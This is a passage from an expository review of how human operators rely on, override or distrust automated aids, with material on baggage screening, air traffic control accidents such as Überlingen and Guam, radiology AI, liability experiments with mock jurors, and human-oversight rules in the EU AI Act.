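An operator may lose faith in an aid after seeing it make an obvious mistake. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with a visual search task in which an aid missed either targets that were easy to see or ones that were hard to see. According to Chavaillaz and colleagues, people who had seen the aid miss easy targets trusted their own judgement over the aid's, even on complex images where the aid was right. They also became more willing to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other objects.

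An aid that makes obvious mistakes can still be useful on harder images. Distrusting it would be sensible if it were a human colleague, because someone who overlooks a pistol in plain view will probably also overlook one under a laptop. But software can fail on different images from people. Chavaillaz and colleagues note, for example, that automated explosives detection is better than screeners at finding explosive material without wires or a detonator. An aid that wrongly marks a bar of soap may still find an explosive that the screener cannot see.

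The experiment with 120 students tested false alarms instead of misses. When the aid wrongly framed an object in a harmless bag, half of the students saw an object that looked something like a weapon, such as part of a roller that resembled a gun. The other half saw an object that looked nothing like one, such as a plastic box. The researchers expected these silly errors to lower trust, but trust did not differ between the groups. Students who saw the silly errors accepted 70 percent of alarms, compared with 79 percent in the other group, and performed better, with a *d′* of 2.57 compared with 2.14.

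The students may have complied less because the silly alarms were easier to reject, without becoming more suspicious of the others, so their lower compliance probably wasn't under-use. False frames made up about 19 percent of the alarms, averaged over the better and the worse aid. If the two groups accepted true alarms equally often, the gap in compliance would mean that students rejected about half of all false frames only because they looked silly. Those extra rejections would also be roughly enough to explain the better *d′*.

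The evidence that obvious errors cause unjustified overriding therefore comes more from misses than from false alarms. An obvious miss may worry people more because they can imagine the consequences, or because a silent aid doesn't remind them what it is good at. How an error looks may matter more than whether it is a miss or a false alarm. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that also used a simulated baggage task, found that false alarms from an aid that was right 95 percent of the time harmed performance no more than misses did.

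### Experts and novices

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) found that professionals overrode an aid's alarms less often than beginners did, which seems to contradict the idea that self-confidence leads people to override. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives, half of each group with an aid that was wrong on a quarter of the images but never missed a weapon. The screeners accepted 76 percent of its alarms and the students 58 percent, although the screeners rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 and the students at 4.4. The two groups' trust in the aid did not differ reliably.

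That comparison covers only 12 screeners and 15 students, because three of the screeners who had the aid switched it off for most or all of the task. It also measures only how often participants agreed with the aid's alarms. About three-quarters of those alarms were correct, so a screener who ignored the aid and judged every bag perfectly would still have "accepted" at least 75 percent of them. The aid improved the students' *d′*, which averaged 1.32, but not the screeners', which averaged 2.31. The simplest reading is that the screeners mostly recognized the weapons themselves and agreed with the aid because both were right.

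The students' decisions about bags the aid did not flag are clearer evidence of under-use. The aid never missed a weapon, so all of these bags were safe, yet the students rejected 12 percent of them and the screeners rejected 4 percent. But nobody had told them that the aid never missed, so they could not have known that all of these overrides were mistakes.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that radiologists relied less on AI than non-radiologist doctors did and were less affected by its errors. A person with better evidence should give the aid's evidence relatively less weight, so an expert who overrides more often than a novice may be using the aid just as well.

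Expertise becomes a problem when it does not extend to the case at hand. The weapons in the 2019 experiment were guns and knives, which screeners recognize easily. In the study by Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, screeners ignored about half of one aid's true alarms for explosives that were hard to see. Their confidence in recognizing guns and knives may have carried over to targets that the software detected better than they did, although neither study tested this.

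### Advice that does not match the controller's plan

A controller can reject advice without thinking it wrong, because two aircraft on crossing paths can pass safely in several ways. The controller may turn the first behind the second, the second behind the first, or both a little. In a 2014 study, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested how much it matters whether an aid's solution matches the controller's own. They recorded how controllers solved conflicts and later showed them their own solutions as if they came from an automated aid. The controllers accepted these more readily than other solutions, but still rejected 25 percent of their own.

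*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers. Nine were trainees who had just started supervised work, and five were experienced. In the first week, each controller met the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Two weeks later, an aid proposed solutions to it, some modeled on the controller's own and some on a colleague's. The researchers told the controllers that every solution would keep the aircraft apart, though not necessarily in the best way.

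The trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance with so few decisions. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, whatever the style, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Rejecting advice takes effort, and they had little reason to make that effort in a simulation where every proposal was safe.

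The researchers also tested whether controllers were biased against machines, by telling the experienced group that some solutions came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted too many of both for any difference to show. In a questionnaire, however, they rated the "human" solutions somewhat safer and closer to their own, although the two sets were equivalent.

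Controllers' inconsistency may explain much of the original 25 percent rejection rate. Seven of the 14 controllers always turned the first aircraft they dealt with behind the other, and four always turned it in front. The remaining three did each twice. If one of these three rejected a copy of their own earlier solution, they might have preferred the alternative that day. To show a prejudice against automated advice, researchers would need to compare the rejection rate with how often controllers depart from their own earlier solutions without an aid.

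A controller can also have a good reason to prefer a familiar plan. Controllers must watch whether their instructions work, which may be easier when the plan fits their usual method. The three researchers suggest that new aids should at first imitate each controller's style, then gradually introduce better solutions as trust grows. They acknowledge that such an aid might copy people's errors, and that personal styles could make it harder to hand traffic over to a colleague.

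### Misjudged probabilities

Doctors may believe that an aid is accurate and still fail to work out what its advice implies. The best evidence is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest x-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the x-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, or both. The AI, a research program from 2019, used only the x-ray.

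The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing them the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did adjust their estimates toward the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Only 16 percent of the radiologists said afterward that the AI was inaccurate, so distrust is not an obvious explanation.

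Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a formula that, in simplified form, is

final odds of disease = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (the radiologist's own odds)^*d*.

For an ideal radiologist, both exponents are 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight, an error the researchers call automation neglect. They found that radiologists made this error and also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, though both came partly from the same x-ray.

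An invented case shows how the errors interact. A radiologist sees a faint patch on a lung and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a 20 percent probability. The AI's output is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. But much of that output reflects the same patch, and among patients with such a patch, the output is only twice as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The correct odds are therefore 2 to 4, a 33 percent probability.

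| What the radiologist does | Estimated probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 20% |
| Allows for the overlap and gives full weight | 33% |
| Ignores the overlap but gives half weight (*b* = ½) | 43% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives full weight | 69% |

The radiologist in the third row gives the AI too little weight and still moves too far toward it. Simply urging this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse. In the researchers' model, a radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight always benefits from it on average, because some use of good information is better than none. Advice can become harmful when the radiologist fails to allow for overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly finds that informative advice can leave people worse off than no advice when they misjudge the overlap.

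A later experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), again found that people gave an AI's probability estimates too little weight relative to their own first assessments. They gave the estimates more weight when they believed the AI was more accurate, so trust still matters even if it isn't the whole explanation.

These findings are consistent with the experiments in which radiologists accepted wrong ratings from an AI. Those experiments measured how radiologists responded when the advice was wrong. Anyone who gives advice any weight will follow some bad advice, and can still give too little weight to advice that is mostly good.

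### When the operator knows more

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. A patch on an x-ray could be pus, fluid or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. The AI did not have the history, so a radiologist who overrode it for that reason could well have been right. Controllers have a similar advantage when they know from the radio what a pilot is about to do.

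Participants in most laboratory experiments lack this advantage. They judge colored dots or look for a knife in an isolated image, and know nothing about the case beyond what is on the screen. Such experiments can show how well people combine two readings of an image, but they probably exaggerate how often overriding is a mistake at work, where the operator may have spoken to the pilot or read the patient's file.

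The benchmarks also treat both kinds of error as equally bad. In Madhavan's experiment, students rejected 15 percent of the "no target" messages from the better aid. If its error rate was the same for bags with and without knives, fewer than 3 percent of those messages were wrong, so at least four in five of the rejections were mistakes. At a checkpoint where a missed knife was 100 times as bad as a needless search, they would still have been worthwhile if more than one in 100 had found a knife. (Overriding can also protect the operator from blame, which is a different matter.)

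The standard for a right answer can also be uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of the abnormalities have no definitive test. A radiologist who correctly disagreed with both the AI and the panel would have counted as wrong.

### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

To find out whether overrides are sensible, an airport or hospital can compare what they save with what they cost over many cases. With *R* as the cost ratio, dismissing alarms is worthwhile if

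false alarms avoided > *R* × dangers missed,

and acting despite silence is worthwhile if

*R* × dangers found > needless actions.

Suppose screeners dismiss 1,000 alarms, and two of those bags contain a weapon. The screeners are right 99.8 percent of the time and avoid 998 needless searches. But the dismissals are worthwhile only if a missed weapon is less than 499 times as bad as a needless search.

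The same number of overrides can reflect good or bad judgment, so it also matters when operators override. Useful overrides should be concentrated where the aid's evidence is weak or where the operator has information the aid lacks. If a radiologist rejects the AI's advice as often when its confidence is high as when it is low, and can give no reason from the patient's history, the overrides are closer to random. Asking operators to record a brief reason before they learn the outcome would help to distinguish useful overrides from arbitrary ones.

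It is harder to find out what happened in the cases operators dismissed. Airports could search a random sample of flagged bags that screeners had cleared, and use test images to measure how often screeners miss weapons, since real weapons are too rare. In mammography, cancer registries eventually supply most of this information.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used follow-up scans to judge overrides in routine hospital work, where an AI looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists overrode the AI's negative results less often than its positive ones, but when they did override a negative result and diagnose a clot, later imaging was more likely to support their decision. Follow-up scans are an imperfect check because not every patient has one, a clot may dissolve before the scan, and the person reading the scan may know the first diagnosis. A hospital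 could avoid these problems by having another radiologist reread a random sample of the original scans without seeing the AI's result or the first radiologist's decision.

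## Who is blamed and who may override

The best threshold for acting on an alarm depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do to everyone affected. Operators also face personal consequences, such as a lawsuit, a reprimand or a supervisor's complaint about the length of the line. If these consequences make a miss better or worse, relative to a false alarm, for the operator than it is for everyone affected, even an operator who understands the aid perfectly can have reason to make a decision that is wrong for the passenger or patient.

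### The operator's own cost ratio

Radiologists may be sued for missing a cancer but rarely for recalling a woman needlessly. A needless recall puts the woman through extra imaging and anxiety, while the radiologist risks little more than a high recall rate in the next audit. A radiologist who considered only these penalties would recall too many women.

An aid leaves a record that can help or hurt the radiologist in court. If the software marked a tumor that the radiologist dismissed, a lawyer can show the jury the mark. If the software marked nothing, the radiologist can reply that it missed the tumor too. The radiologist therefore has two private cost ratios, one for marked images and one for unmarked images.

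Under the optimal rule, the ratio between the two thresholds depends only on the quality of the aid, because the cost ratio is the same after an alarm as after silence. With private costs it becomes

(threshold after an alarm) / (threshold after silence) = [*F*(1 − *H*)] / [*H*(1 − *F*)] × (*R* after silence / *R* after an alarm).

Suppose a radiologist uses the invented aid, which catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly marks 10 percent of healthy women, in a population where 6.6 women in 1,000 have cancer. The odds of cancer are about 1 to 17 after a mark and 1 to 1,350 without one. Suppose also that a missed cancer harms patients 100 times as much as a needless recall does, but harms the radiologist 200 times as much if the aid marked the cancer and only 50 times as much if it didn't.

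| | Marked image that looks harmless | Unmarked image that looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own evidence | 10 to 1 for harmless | 20 to 1 for cancer |
| Chance of cancer | 1 in 168 | 1 in 69 |
| Better for patients | Clear | Recall |
| Better for the radiologist | Recall | Clear |

This radiologist has judged the probabilities correctly, though to an observer they would seem to have automation bias. Changing their decisions would therefore require different penalties rather than a course on the aid's errors.

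The consequences of an error for the operator also depend on whether anyone discovers it. Since airports rarely learn of a missed weapon unless it was a test, a screener who cared only about penalties would concentrate on the kinds of weapon that appear in the tests. For air traffic controllers, the personal consequences of an error are probably closer to the public ones, at least for false alarms, because a controller who orders a needless turn also has to handle the extra work it creates.

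### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether an AI's output changes how people judge a radiologist. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had found the abnormality, and in others the AI had missed it too. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports the share of participants who held the radiologist liable.

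| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who had no AI.

If patients were equally likely to sue in both cases and won the same damages, these figures would make a miss about 1.5 times as costly to the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed, and 1.2 times as costly when it had found the cancer. Both figures are much smaller than the fourfold difference in the invented example. A stored AI finding might also make patients more likely to sue, which the experiment did not test.

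AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, about the same as when the AI had also missed it. In breast screening, a defense lawyer could cite a higher figure, since about 94 percent of the hypothetical aid's marks would be false.

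Even so, a court sees only the cases that went wrong. If a radiologist clears 168 women like the one in the first column of the table, one of those decisions is wrong, and a jury hears about that case but not the 167 correct ones.

The group's 2026 follow-up varied how many times a radiologist reviewed a brain scan. In each case an AI had flagged the scan, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

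Reading a mammogram twice, once before and once after seeing the AI's advice, may therefore do more to protect the radiologist from blame than the patient from error. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, judging the mammogram first did little to stop radiologists from following the AI's mistakes, though reading twice could still help in other ways. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI had missed the abnormality.

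Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Bernstein also told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so the percentages may soon be out of date. Because both experiments tested potential jurors, the results give radiologists a reason to agree with AI more often than they should, but do not show that radiologists act on it.

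### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

Fear of blame could also help by making operators check the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students on a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Holding students accountable for their response time or for how well they tracked a target did not reduce these errors.

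Those results fit the idea that people put their effort where they expect others to judge them. An airport that tells screeners to be careful but holds them accountable for the length of the line may get faster screening and little extra checking.

Imposing accountability worked less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes with automated aids that sometimes failed. Pilots the researchers made accountable did not perform significantly better than the others. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation made fewer errors. Perhaps an experimenter can add little to the responsibility pilots already feel. The researchers found the link with felt accountability in an analysis after the fact, so it's also possible that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

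*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found that accountability helped people using a poor aid. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. An aid that is wrong 40 percent of the time gives people many errors to catch, whereas accountable operators using an aid that fails once in a thousand cases may check just as hard and find almost none.

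### How much the operator contributes

It makes more sense to hold people accountable if they could have changed the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organization assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's influence on what happens. A screener may have a duty to keep bombs off aircraft but little influence on which bags officers open.

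Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility with information theory. Let *X* be the operator's decision and *Y* the aid's output. Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable something is. (It is unrelated to the *H* used for the hit rate.) The operator's share is

responsibility = H(*X* given *Y*) / H(*X*).

The denominator is how unpredictable the operator's decisions are to someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is how unpredictable they remain once that person has seen the aid's output. If the operator always does what the aid indicates, the decisions are fully predictable from its output and the share is 0. If the output doesn't help predict the operator's decisions at all, the share is 1.

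In the baggage example, one bag in 10,000 is dangerous and the cost ratio is 10,000. If the screener has a *d′* of 2.56 and makes errors unrelated to the aid's, the shares are as follows.

| Arrangement | Screener's share |
|---|---|
| Aid decides which bags officers search | 0 |
| Screener decides, using ideal thresholds, with an aid as good as the screener | about 0.7 |
| The same, with an aid that has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate | about 0.3 |

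The screener in the last row is as skilled and conscientious as before. The aid has improved, so the screener now has less reason to depart from its output.

Douer and Meyer compared these theoretical shares with people's behavior in two laboratory experiments, in which participants classified items using aids of varying quality. The theoretical shares correlated strongly with both the shares measured from participants' decisions and how responsible participants felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had an excellent aid. They overrode it too often and so took on more responsibility than they should have, much like the people who underused good aids in the dot and baggage experiments.

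The measure doesn't distinguish good contributions from bad ones. An operator who flipped a coin and ignored the aid would have a share of 1. Because the measure is an average over many decisions, it also can't be used to determine who caused a particular accident. A more practical use would be to compare an operator's measured share with the theoretical one for the same job. A share far below the theoretical one would suggest that the operator was accepting the aid's output without using their own evidence. A share far above it would probably mean that the operator was overriding too much.

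### Taking the decision away from the operator

An organization can avoid the problem of private incentives by removing the operator's choice. When every explosives alarm automatically leads to a search, a screener cannot clear a flagged bag to keep the line moving, and nobody can blame the screener for clearing it.

Requiring officers to search every flagged bag also discards the screener's evidence about those bags. In the same example of 100,000 bags, an ideal screener who could override the tool in both directions would make errors equivalent to about 9,600 needless searches. If the screener could use judgement only on unflagged bags, the total would rise to about 14,800. But the rule is much better than letting a screener override alarms and dismiss half of the true ones, as professionals did with difficult targets in one experiment. That screener would let through 4.5 bombs in flagged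 bags alone, equivalent to 45,000 needless searches.

Radiologists are normally free to disagree with the software. Recalling a patient does more harm than searching a bag, so following every false mark would do a lot of harm. Radiologists may also have information that the software lacks. Because they are free to disagree, they are responsible for the result, and the mock jurors were harder on them when the AI had been right.

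Controllers fall in between, because they have to consider a conflict alert but choose how to resolve the conflict. However, an instruction to climb or descend from the onboard system TCAS takes priority over the controller's instruction. This rule was unclear until after a collision in 2002.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at the same altitude over southern Germany. They collided over Überlingen. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

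A controller in Zurich for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, was responsible for both aircraft. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar system, so he had no visual conflict alert, and his main telephone line to neighboring centers was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing but could not reach him by phone.

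He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. The German investigators' final report gives the following sequence.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
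| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

An early account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), puts the TCAS instruction just before the controller's. The final report puts the controller's first, which makes the crew's decision easier to understand, because they had already been told to descend when TCAS contradicted that instruction. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. Another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too.

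Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, reconstructed the events from the perspectives of both crews and the controller, who each had different information. The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. He believed his order had solved the problem and turned to an aircraft landing at a nearby airport. The Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing was descending on instructions from its own TCAS.

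TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A crew that overrides its instruction therefore also affects the other aircraft. The Boeing correctly descended, which would have increased the distance between the two aircraft if the Tupolev had climbed. But the Tupolev also descended, so the Boeing's descent put it back in the Tupolev's path. Even a crew that generally trusts controllers more than TCAS should follow TCAS in this situation, because the other crew is probably following it too.

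The written rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. According to Albright (2012), American regulations told pilots to follow TCAS, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, did not address such conflicts. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. A pilot could reasonably take that to mean that the controller had priority. The German report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, says the design of TCAS allows pilots only to follow its instructions.

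A similar conflict had occurred in Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines jets an instruction that contradicted TCAS. The jets, with 677 people aboard, narrowly missed each other, and Albright reports that 11 people were seriously injured. Japanese investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS priority, but they did not publish their report until 11 days after the collision in Germany. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003.

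Under ICAO's procedures, controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports that TCAS has issued an instruction. They are also not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until it returns to its clearance.

### The disabled warning at Guam

Organizations can also take away an operator's choice of whether to heed an alarm by disabling the alarm. Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The radar facility there had the same kind of minimum safe altitude warning as other American facilities, but it had been disabled across almost all of the area it covered.

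According to *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), settings prepared in March 1993 deliberately restricted Guam's minimum safe altitude warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The ring covered less than 4 percent of the area within 55 miles and excluded the approach to the runway.

The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reports investigators' conclusion that a working system would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact and would probably have alerted the approach controller. That is more than twice the warning the conflict alert gave in the 2025 Washington collision. The controller would still have had to reach the crew, and the crew would have had to climb in time.

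Controllers at Guam put up with the nuisance alerts every day, while the passengers who would benefit from a true one were elsewhere. People in that position can easily give too much weight to false alarms. A controller who dismisses an alert has at least looked at one aircraft on one night, but disabling the system dismissed every future alert before anyone could look at the aircraft involved. A controller who did not know about the change could also have wrongly taken the system's silence to mean that aircraft were safe.

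The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain's poor execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the FAA's deliberate disabling of the warning system as a contributing factor. It also found the approach controller's performance substandard, partly because he stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower. The disabled system would also have been monitoring the flight.

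### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to ensure that people can override AI systems the law classes as high-risk. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires makers to supply each system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias".

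These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as certain biometric systems, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. SpringLex's *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation* lists medical devices among these products, so the 2028 date covers most AI programs that read mammograms. Manufacturers had wanted high-risk rules for medical technology to come only through medical device law, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

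The rules might still not cover many programs in use in 2028. A model already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14.

The article mostly does not apply directly to baggage screening or air traffic control. European officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they write detailed rules for airport security equipment that uses AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 102*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a similar duty for AI used as a safety component in civil aviation. Neither provision gives a screener the right to clear a bag the machine has flagged.

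Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's duty on automation bias will work. The duty falls on the company that makes the system, but the bias also depends on workload, training and other conditions that the hospital controls. A company might print a warning in the manual and think it had done enough. Skitka's first experiment supports their concern, because the students over-relied on an aid they knew could be wrong.

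Enforcement would also be difficult, because a single wrong decision can't show that the radiologist relied too much on the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records, for example by checking time stamps to see whether the overseer took long enough to think. But a skilled reader may also decide quickly when the image is easy, so time stamps would be most useful over many cases.

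They also raise the opposite danger, that a company might design its product to make users doubt good advice, because the article mentions over-reliance but not bias against automation. Patients would suffer some of the harm from the resulting errors.

A legal power to override may also be of little use in practice. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists as a common mistake the assumption that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. A radiologist who has that authority but only 20 seconds per examination may not have time to use it. Article 14 also would not change how a jury judged a radiologist who overrode the system and missed a cancer.

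### Blame and final authority

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, while the technology and the organization behind it keep their reputations. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The argument is based on well-known accidents, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and on media coverage of them.

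Cases chosen for their fame can show that individual operators are blamed, but not how often. The Überlingen collision is only partly such a case. In February 2004, before the investigators had published their final report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller, Peter Nielsen. But the final report criticized Skyguide, Nielsen's employer, most widely, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and the company accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. The NTSB also put most of the blame for the Washington collision on the FAA.

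Accident investigators look for every cause that somebody could remove, including problems with staffing, equipment and rules. A malpractice jury decides the narrower question of whether a particular doctor met the standard of care. Elish's argument may therefore apply better to radiologists than to controllers. Bernstein's mock jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment can't show how they would have divided blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the company that made the AI.

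One reply to Elish is that somebody must have final authority and answer for the decision. No designer can foresee every case, and two authorities giving opposite orders can be worse than one imperfect authority, as Überlingen showed. Operators would also have less reason to check if nobody had to answer for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's emphasis on over-reliance could reflect a similar choice to leave decisions to humans and accept some human error.

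But a person need not have final authority in every situation. ICAO gave it to TCAS for the last seconds before a possible collision, when TCAS has better information than the controller and both crews must act on the same plan. Aircraft makers have also divided authority between pilots and software differently. Airbus's flight software normally stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two companies and concludes that each approach has its own risks and that both need clear and consistent communication with pilots.

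Elish's argument is also compatible with giving one person the final decision. Elish objects to blaming people for decisions they had no real chance to make differently. A hospital could let the radiologist decide and still judge the decision by what the radiologist knew at the time, including how often the AI's marks were false and how many minutes the schedule allowed. If the radiologist had looked carefully and recorded a sound reason for dismissing the mark, the hospital would blame its own choice of software and staffing for the missed cancer before blaming the radiologist.

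## How the work is divided between operator and machine

An organization can decide which cases an operator sees and who makes the final decision on them. The best evidence on how to divide the work comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared several arrangements in ordinary clinics. An AI program can advise the radiologist during the reading, act as a separate second reader, sort women by risk so that radiologists look most closely at those most likely to have cancer, or clear some women without anyone examining their mammograms. The arrangements differ mainly in what happens after the program makes a mistake.

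| What the aid does | If it misses a cancer | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advises during the reading | The radiologist may still find it, but may take the lack of a mark as reassurance | The radiologist dismisses the alarm or recalls the woman needlessly |
| Acts as a second reader | One radiologist may find it unaided | Radiologists discuss the case and can dismiss the alarm |
| Sorts women by risk | One radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two | Two radiologists read it instead of one |
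| Clears women by itself | Nobody looks, and the cancer appears later | A radiologist reads the mammogram as usual |

European screening programs normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram and colleagues discuss any that either of them finds suspicious. Most trials of AI compare it with double reading. A 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, averaged the results of the three best prospective studies but advised readers not to use the average, because the studies had tested AI in different roles, one sorting mammograms, one acting as a second reader and one advising a single radiologist.

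### Early computer-aided detection

Software that advises radiologists while they read images has the longest history. It spread quickly after 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, shows why the results were disappointing. In the test, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had cleared, including 31 from women who later developed cancer. The software marked 82 percent of the mammograms of women without cancer. With its help, the radiologists found 42 percent of the cancers instead of 32 percent, but they also recalled 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17 percent. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they distinguished women with cancer from those without, was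 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it, so they could have achieved the same result by recalling women on weaker evidence.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American mammography between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists recalled more healthy women for further tests after their clinics installed computer-aided detection software, without clearly finding more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied later digital mammograms and found no benefit either. Radiologists detected about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without the software.

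Newer programs seem to do better in the same role. In AI-STREAM, a recent Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. Recalls did not change significantly, so a lower threshold for recall does not obviously explain the gain here.

### The aid as a second reader

A second reader that works separately cannot mislead the first. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program all read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare pairings. One radiologist and the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, with a margin of error from no difference to 9 percent more. The AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, a gap that could be due to chance. Even when the AI read alone, people discussed the mammograms it flagged before recalling anyone.

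*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI as an extra reader after two radiologists. The study followed 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the usual readers had cleared. Reviewers re-examined these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers.

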